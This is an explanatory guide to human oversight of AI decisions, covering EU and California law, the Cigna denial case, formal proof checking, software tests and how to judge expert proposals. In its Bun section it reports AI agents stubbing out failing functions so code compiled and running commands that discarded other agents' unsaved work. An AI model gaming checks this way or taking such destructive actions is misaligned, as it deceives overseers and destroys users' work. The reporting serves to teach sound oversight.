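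The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, appoints the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists a decision about them.

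Neither article sets a minimum time per case or, as a general rule, requires a person to examine each output. Cigna's doctors had medical training and could presumably have refused to sign, so on paper they had competence and authority. A regulator could argue that someone with 1.2 seconds per case lacks "necessary support" or cannot interpret the output, but the Act doesn't define "necessary support" or "interpret". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says more generally that there are no clear standards yet for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

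The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera feed to a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately, so it would not be enough for the second to sign off on the first's conclusion. If each had the 75 per cent catch rate of the bank's reviewers and their mistakes were independent, only one wrong match in sixteen would get past both. But two people comparing the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake, so the real proportion could be much higher.

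EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, someone can lose their liberty because of a false match.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them less than a month before that date, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

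| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design could therefore avoid the oversight duties for years.

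The same reform weakened a duty that already applied. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI knew enough about it. They now have to help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The GDPR: when a score is already the decision

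The bank cannot wait until 2027, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Each exception requires safeguards, including the chance for the person to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

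A 15-euro refund hardly meets that threshold, so Article 22 is unlikely to stop the bank from letting its agent grant small refunds. Freezing an account could easily meet it, especially if the freeze leaves someone unable to pay rent. The bank would then need one of the three exceptions to let the agent freeze accounts alone, and a reviewer who checks each freeze within the hour would help provide the safeguards.

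The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an essay on how people lose the skills that oversight needs, notes that regulators do not accept token reviews, so a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". The reviewer must be able to overturn the result and know enough to assess the evidence behind it. Similarly, in 2025 the UK Parliament amended the UK version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers may specify what counts as meaningful.

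In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether a machine's output is itself a decision. The case is better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

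This left OQ with nobody who could explain the refusal. The lender had made the decision but generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed that it had not made any decision.

The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. First, there must be a decision, a term the court read broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision must be solely automated, as the calculation of the score was. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and refused almost everyone whose score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when lenders rely this heavily on a score, producing it is already an automated decision. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and had to give people like OQ meaningful information about the logic involved.

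Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling rests on the German court's description of what lenders do. A lender that treated the score as one factor among many might get a different ruling. Under the SCHUFA test, a score that nearly always settles the outcome can count as the decision even if it is accurate, so an organisation needs to know how often its people depart from the system's proposals.

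On this reasoning, Cigna's case would look weak in the EU. The doctors' signatures added little to the software's flag, so the flag could count as the decision. The reasoning may not apply directly, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies and the court stressed the gap in protection that this created. At Cigna, as at the invented bank, one company runs the software and employs the reviewer. It would therefore be simpler to treat the denial itself as the decision and ask whether the doctor's involvement was meaningful. It is hard to see how it could be when the doctor spent 1.2 seconds on the case and did not open the file.

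The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), which opposed the plan. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

### California: someone who has looked

California has gone further than the EU in spelling out what a reviewer must do. Under new privacy rules, businesses will owe consumers certain rights, such as access and opting out, when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about them. DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. A business stays outside these requirements if its decisions have enough human involvement, which the rules define in three parts. As quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA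 Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
- review and analyse that output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Cigna's doctors might meet the first and third conditions. They would fail the second, because the patient's file is relevant information and they did not open it. Failing the test would not make the denials illegal under these rules, but it would bring the consumer rights into play. (The state's privacy law exempts much of the medical information that insurers hold, so the rules might not reach the claims at all.)

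A business can also offer an appeal to a human reviewer in place of an opt-out. According to the National Law Review, this reviewer must consider the information the consumer provides, understand the system's output and have the authority to change the result.

The rules give businesses a reason to employ real reviewers, but do not require businesses to consider where reviewers are most useful. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency revised the risk assessment requirements to delete language about evaluating the need for human involvement.

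*California SB 1120* (2024), a health insurance law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, is stricter. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances.

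If this law had applied to the 2022 denials, Cigna's main defenses would not have helped it much. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it would not matter whether PxDx is AI. It also covers reviews after treatment. It sets no minimum time, but a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case and never opens the clinical history has not considered it. However, the law does not reach many plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law shields those plans from state insurance rules.

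The ban covers denials, delays and changes, but not approvals. The bank could make a similar distinction by letting its agent grant small refunds while a person considers each refusal. That would save reviewing time and protect customers from wrongful refusals, but the bank would have to find wrongly granted refunds some other way, such as by auditing a sample.

### Weapons

Governments have not agreed on a comparable rule for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This does not necessarily mean that they must approve each strike. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 they asked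 a group of experts to draft elements of an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

### Who answers when an approved action proves wrong

The AI Act and the GDPR place their duties mainly on organisations, and SB 1120 makes the health plan liable to penalties. But people may still blame the reviewer whose name is on a wrong action.

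*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish examines the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts nevertheless blamed operator error. Elish also examines Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but automation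 had also left them with little practice at this kind of flying. These are selected cases, so they show that operators can be blamed for accidents the system contributed to, but not how often this happens.

Expecting blame may change what reviewers decide. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this among bail judges in Kentucky. The judges already had access to an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not demand money as a condition of release for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same, so better predictions could not explain any effect of the recommendation.

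Albright compared cases that received the new lenient recommendation with high-risk cases that did not, before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of that rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had used the risk level before the policy, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had apparently used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, those near the line between moderate and high risk.

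Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge could learn almost nothing new about them from a risk label, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges less to lose from a mistake, because if a released defendant committed a crime, some of the blame would now go to whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this account, but they do not show what the judges were thinking. Some may have followed the recommendation because it was easier, or because they took it as an instruction from the state. The rise in lenient decisions also does not show whether the judges were right to follow the recommendation.

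Albright's judges could share the blame for a mistake with an algorithm because its official recommendation was in the file. Elish's pilots took the blame for a system's failure, having had to take over when the automation stopped, with no recommendation to point to. A reviewer at the bank is more like the judges. If she approves a wrong refund, she can say that the agent proposed it, but if she overrides a correct proposal and a customer complains, the mistake is hers alone. Unless the bank treats the two kinds of mistake alike, its reviewers have a reason to approve proposals they doubt, even with full authority to reject them.

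### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. They do not reliably catch an algorithm's errors, and they often misjudge when to depart from its advice. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because an agency may promise that a person will check a flawed tool in order to justify adopting it, when it could not otherwise defend the tool. The requirement also lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to front-line staff.

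Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. None of the laws above requires quite this. SB 1120, the strictest of them, requires a clinician to consider the case but doesn't require the insurer to show that its clinicians catch wrong denials.

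But a human decision-maker can do more than catch errors. People affected by a decision may need someone they can ask for reasons and try to persuade. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, and thinks it matters at least as much whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. OQ had trouble doing this with SCHUFA, and would have had trouble even if her score had been accurate.

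Under SB 1120, when an insurer denies, delays or changes a treatment, its written notice to the patient's doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number or extension. A clinician who has signed thousands of denials without reading them would have to explain individual ones to other doctors. That could discourage bulk signing even if nobody measures how often the clinician catches errors.

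This reply to Green is strongest where people challenge decisions. Rucker and colleagues cite an estimate in a Cigna document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that is right, giving people a contact name would leave most wrong denials in place. The named clinician could also become the scapegoat that Elish describes, if they have neither the time to read the file nor the power to change the outcome. The bank can reduce both risks by naming someone who can reopen the case and, as Green demands, by not relying on its reviewers until it has evidence that they catch mistakes.

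## Checking a proposal with a proof, a test or a trial run

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they can quickly tell whether a proposal is right. At the invented bank, a reviewer can quickly confirm a double charge from the shop's records. Mathematicians and programmers have developed unusually good quick checks, and the bank can learn from how those checks work and what they miss.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

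Suppose an AI system proposes that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Someone looking for the factors from scratch could divide 8,633 by each prime number in turn, and would need 24 divisions to reach 89, the first one that works. Someone who already has the proposal needs one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. Multiplying two 20-digit primes on paper takes about 400 single-digit multiplications, but dividing their product by one prime after another would take more than 200 quadrillion divisions. (Better methods of factoring exist, but they are still much slower than multiplying.)

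This check takes little work because the proposal includes the evidence for it. If the system instead proposes that 8,641 is prime, which is true, there is nothing to multiply, so a person who has only the claim must try the same 24 divisions as someone starting from scratch. A claim that one repayment plan is the best available is also hard to check, because it is a claim about every other plan.

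The proposer can sometimes make a proposal easier to check. A mathematician who claims that a large number is prime can attach a certificate, a set of extra numbers that makes the claim quick to confirm. The bank could likewise require its agent to attach the shop's confirmation to every double-charge refund, which would help a reviewer more than a paragraph on why the refund is fair.

A check can be carried out perfectly and still mislead if it answers a different question from the one asked. If the question was about 8,663, the multiplication still works but the answer is wrong. Somebody has to compare the number in the check with the number in the question, and this kind of comparison is much harder when the question is a mathematical theorem.

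### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. A person or an AI system first writes definitions and a statement to prove. The proof must then reach that statement using only steps that Lean's rules allow. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and Lean rejects the proof if any step is invalid. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, this yes-or-no result means nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

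An author could cheat by marking a gap with Lean's keyword "sorry", which lets Lean check the rest of the file with a step missing, or by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Both are easy to detect. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) counts a machine-written proof as successful only if it uses neither.

Lean checks a proof of the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the statement a reader has in mind. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 3 and 17. Karazoupis deliberately changed the condition so that the sum of the two primes minus the even number must equal 0. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so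 3 + 3 − 20 gives 0. The pair 3 and 3 therefore satisfies the altered statement for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards.

The proof rightly passed six kernel checks, because the altered statement is true. But Karazoupis also checked 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one of them.

Karazoupis planted that mistake, but a subtler one occurred in a major result. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries, including a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI called its manuscripts a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would help others understand them.

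A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced, since a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A proof that something exists guarantees only the properties listed in the theorem's statement, and if the list is too short, a different object may also satisfy it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

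The announced result held up, but Lean's verification of the first theorem had not been enough to establish it. The committee had to compare the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, which Douglas and colleagues were still doing in early November, a week after the announcement.

Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading a proof. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, it included a file listing the twelve main theorems, their locations in the code, and the axioms each one used. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking the translation had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. They would also have to read any unfamiliar definitions behind those statements.

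Shared definitions would reduce that work. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that subject experts guide the building of reusable formal libraries. Once experts have examined a definition in such a library, people who check later theorems that use it don't have to examine it again.

Software could also make the comparison, but no tool can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. Their result is about all possible texts, so an expert or a program may still get a particular statement right.

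The same paper raises a separate problem with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents found that solutions of these equations can "blow up". Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the written paper. If the formal statement accurately expresses the theorem, the theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written paper cannot assume that a computer has checked it.

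### More proofs than readers, and too little credit

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts to between $100 and $1,000. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within 24 hours of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also repaired fourteen other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

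For a proof without a Lean version, checking can take more effort than producing it did. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts spend two days in October grading five AI systems' solutions to ten problems. That is at least 1.2 expert-days per solution, since there were at most 50 solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered all ten problems for $36. At 1.2 expert-days each, 722 manuscripts would take about 870 expert-days to check. The real figure could be quite different, because the First Proof problems had known solutions of at most twelve pages and the experts also graded writing and citations.

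Some mathematicians have objections beyond the workload. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association also accuses OpenAI of ignoring an independent advisory group that had asked AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI says it drew on the same group's advice when deciding how to publish.

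Lean cannot check whether a proof properly credits earlier work. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the work its Yang–Mills construction is based on. The First Proof experts judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, but in seven solutions from a system built around the same model.

In the dispute over Navier–Stokes, Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been putting drafts of his project with a colleague, Alpöge, into an OpenAI coding tool. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions, but the company did not answer that question. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work beforehand.

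In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of its August proofs and argued that nobody should claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated. But readers still have to search the literature, or ask someone who knows it, to find out whose earlier ideas a proof used.

### Tests

Few of an organisation's decisions can be turned into theorems. Programmers more often rely on tests, each of which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The bank's suite, or collection of tests, might include one that tries to refund the same payment twice and checks that the second attempt fails. If the program passes, it behaves as expected on that input, but it may still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

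*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large example. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026, AI agents supervised by its creator, Jarred Sumner, took eleven days to move about 535,000 lines of its code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, which prevents certain memory errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model that the agents used.

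Bun's test suite was written in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old program and the new one, which most rewrites can't do. On one version of Linux, the suite made almost 1.4 million comparisons across about 60,000 tests. Sumner accepted the new code after it had passed every test on all six platforms. Two AI reviewers had also examined each change, and Sumner read a lot of the code himself.

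He also made sure that the tests were really running, with none skipped or deleted. An agent working to pass a check may find a way to do so without doing the job. Earlier, when he had asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The code compiled, but those functions no longer did anything.

Even so, the new version introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the agents had copied an internal check that also performed a necessary step. Zig ran that step in every version of the program, but Rust ran it only in the version developers use to look for bugs, so the fault appeared only in the version for users.

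In another case, the agents left a temporary value of 64 where the original had at least 2,048. This lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner's team fixed all 19 regressions. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that the suite had not kept out of the last Zig version.

Rebuilding the source code of an old video game allows a stricter test. The people who do this have the finished game but not its original code. They write new code, compile it and compare the result with the original game, sometimes byte by byte. If every byte matches, the rebuilt game will behave like the old one. An AI agent can run this comparison after every attempt without waiting for a person. Even if the new code passes, it may still be hard to read or maintain, and it will reproduce any bugs in the original.

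Most code changes are meant to make the program do something new, so they have no original to match. Maintainers, who look after a software project, then have to decide whether to accept a change that passes the tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how often maintainers would accept such changes. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with its own tests.

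Four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, which suggests that maintainers often disagree with each other or apply different standards over time. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model that had 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50.

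After this adjustment, the models' average score from maintainers was still about 24 percentage points lower than their average score on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

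The share may well be lower for current models, since the newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But the maintainers waived their usual requirement that a change come with new tests, which made the AI models' changes more likely to pass.

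Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of 27 problems. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for such tests, and most companies' test suites haven't been screened this way.

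For the bank's refunds, automatic tests could confirm that the payment exists, that the amount matches and that nobody has refunded it already. These tests would take reviewers almost no time and would catch some factual mistakes and most breaches of the rules, but they would not establish whether the customer made the payment.

### Previews, staged release and undo

Sometimes the easiest way to find out what an action does is to try it on a small scale. A *preview* shows what an action would change before it is carried out. If the agent proposes a new rule for freezing accounts, the bank can list every account that the rule would have frozen last month. A reviewer might notice that half of them belong to customers on holiday, which would be hard to guess from the rule. A preview shows only the effects that the bank can calculate, so it would not show that a freeze would have caused a customer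 to miss a rent payment.

In a *staged release*, a few people or cases get the change first. One New Zealand, for example, starts new agents with small groups of customers. Sumner's agents translated three files before attempting all 1,448. After accepting the finished code, he still held back the general release. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the new Bun in June, and other users could choose to install a preview version. Willison (2026), a programmer, found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was higher than that of the latest official release. Sumner reports that Claude Code started up 10 per cent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

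The size of a trial determines which problems it is likely to reveal. If one in a hundred of the agent's proposals is wrong, a trial of 300 proposals has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one wrong proposal. For a mistake that occurs once in a thousand proposals, the bank would need a trial of about 3,000 to have the same chance. Both figures assume that the mistakes are independent and that the trial cases resemble later ones.

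Somebody also has to notice the mistake. Since overpaid customers seldom complain, the bank would have to investigate a sample of the trial refunds.

*Undo* limits the damage from a wrong action if the bank notices in time and has kept what it needs to restore the earlier state. Two minutes into the main translation of Bun, the agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved work. Sumner told them to stop using those commands. When he later ran tests that could overload the computer, he decided that instructions were not enough and set technical limits on memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. An organisation that relies on undo should therefore keep its backups where the agent cannot change them.

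Trials work badly when harm takes a long time to appear. A repayment plan that is slightly too demanding may fail only after six months, when the customer's savings run out, so a two-week trial would not reveal the problem. The bank could watch for early signs, such as a customer's balance falling each month, but it would have to know that those signs predict missed payments.

Other actions, such as making the 6,000-euro transfer or disclosing a customer's address to the wrong person, are hard or impossible to undo, so the check has to come before the action.

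A short delay can allow time for that check. Douglas and colleagues initially kept the Yang–Mills material private while they reviewed it. They argue that a short, fixed delay would let a group like theirs publish a result with an account of what it does and does not establish. They also concluded that the group applying such a policy should not set it. They are releasing material as it arrives, marked as unassessed, until physicists have discussed the question.

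### Choosing a check

1. Write down what would make the proposal wrong. For a disputed payment, this might be evidence that the customer made it, an amount that doesn't match, or an earlier refund. Each may need a different check.
2. Ask for evidence that is quicker to check than to find, such as a shop's confirmation or a formal proof, and get it from the original source where possible. An agent's summary of a document is another thing to check.
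3. Match the check to the claim. Use a formal proof if the claim can be stated exactly, and have an expert who didn't write it read the statement and definitions. Use tests if the right result is known for a good range of inputs, and keep some of them out of the agent's reach. Use a trial if mistakes would show up soon and be reversible.
4. Before a trial, decide how many cases it needs, who will look for mistakes and what result would stop it. If the harm could be delayed or permanent, check before acting, even if that means a wait.
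5. List what the check leaves open and give that part to a person. For a refund, it may be a single factual question. For a repayment plan, it is most of the decision, and the reviewer will have to judge the plan without a direct check.

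## Judging a proposal that cannot be checked directly

When the bank's agent proposes a repayment plan, the reviewer can confirm the income and debts it used, but she has no way to test whether the plan is right. The agent has also processed far more files than she has read. A patient is in a similar position when a doctor recommends a treatment, and so is a board when a consultant recommends a business strategy. Economists and philosophers were studying how to rely on someone who knows more than you do long before AI systems made such proposals.

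### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence goods* for goods and services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after paying. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compare them with three older categories: ordinary goods, such as petrol, whose quality buyers already know; search goods, such as clothes, which buyers need to inspect before buying; and experience goods, such as wine, whose quality buyers learn by consuming them. A car repair is a credence good because the car may run perfectly afterwards and the owner still won't know whether it needed the new part. In an earlier survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that customers still worry after paying the bill, because the mechanic may have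 charged for work he never did or done work the car didn't need.

A repayment plan is a credence good in this sense. If the customer makes every payment, smaller instalments might have worked just as well and left her more to live on. If she misses one, a gentler plan might have failed too. The bank never sees what would have happened under the plans it didn't choose.

Economists who study these markets mostly ask when experts have a reason to exploit their customers' ignorance. A mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair has such a reason. An AI agent earns nothing from a repayment plan, but its developer may have trained it on what people approved, and people who cannot judge a plan's quality will approve one that looks good.

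### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a modern version of the problem, in which a layperson with no time to become an expert has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Against the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called this kind of trust blind, Goldman argues that a layperson who doesn't have an expert's reasons can still have reasons to think they are good. He lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

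Arguments are much weaker evidence when they come from an AI system. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if she can find out. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric. A layperson may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other answers none, which is some sign of greater knowledge. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. A language model writes quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, so the reviewer should give polish no weight. She can still check the exoteric statements. If the agent states that the customer's rent leaves her account on the first of the month, the reviewer can look at the bank statement. She cannot check a claim that customers like this one rarely default on eighteen-month plans unless someone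 shows her the figures.

Agreement from other experts adds less than it seems to if they are not independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To see why the followers add nothing, let *H* be the hypothesis that a plan is sound, *X* the event that the agent recommends it, and *Y* the event that a second adviser agrees. The reviewer should multiply her odds on *H* by

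P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*).

The first fraction measures the evidence from the agent, and the second measures what the second adviser adds. If the second adviser is equally likely to agree with the agent whether the plan is sound or unsound, the second fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if the adviser agrees only 80 or 40 per cent of the time.

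Suppose the reviewer initially gives a plan a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and the agent recommends 90 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of unsound ones. The table shows how confident she should be that the plan is sound after a second adviser agrees with the agent.

| Second adviser | Agrees if the plan is sound | Agrees if the plan is unsound | Reviewer's confidence in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
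| None | – | – | 75% |
| A copy that always agrees | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| A copy that sometimes differs | 95% | 85% | 77% |
| An independent adviser as good as the agent | 90% | 30% | 90% |

Copies of one model share its training and tend to share its errors, so they belong in the middle rows. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges choose between two statements about science or technology, after instructing about half of each panel to start from a false belief. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question, their accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Panels of seven drawn from five different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied invented personal backgrounds, which may explain some of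 the improvement. Disagreement among copies is more useful to a reviewer than agreement, because it suggests that the recommendation depends partly on chance.

Appraisals by other experts transfer reasonably well to AI systems, whose closest equivalent to a medical degree is a test score or an outside evaluation. An outside evaluator can examine a model more closely than most banks could, but the bank should also ask who controlled the appraisal. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, but the evaluation did not cover repayment plans. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post, as METR discloses at the top. Such an evaluation can still be informative, though a reader cannot know what an unrestricted one would have contained.

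The bank still has to check for interests that could bias a proposal, but with an AI system it has to look for them in the vendor's contract and the model's training. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may also have funded more promising drugs. If the vendor charges the bank for each case its agent closes, the vendor gains when customers accept plans quickly. The bank's own instructions matter too, since an agent told to recover as much debt as possible will propose harsher plans. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for an outsider to detect. Models that learned from similar texts and human ratings could share such a bias.

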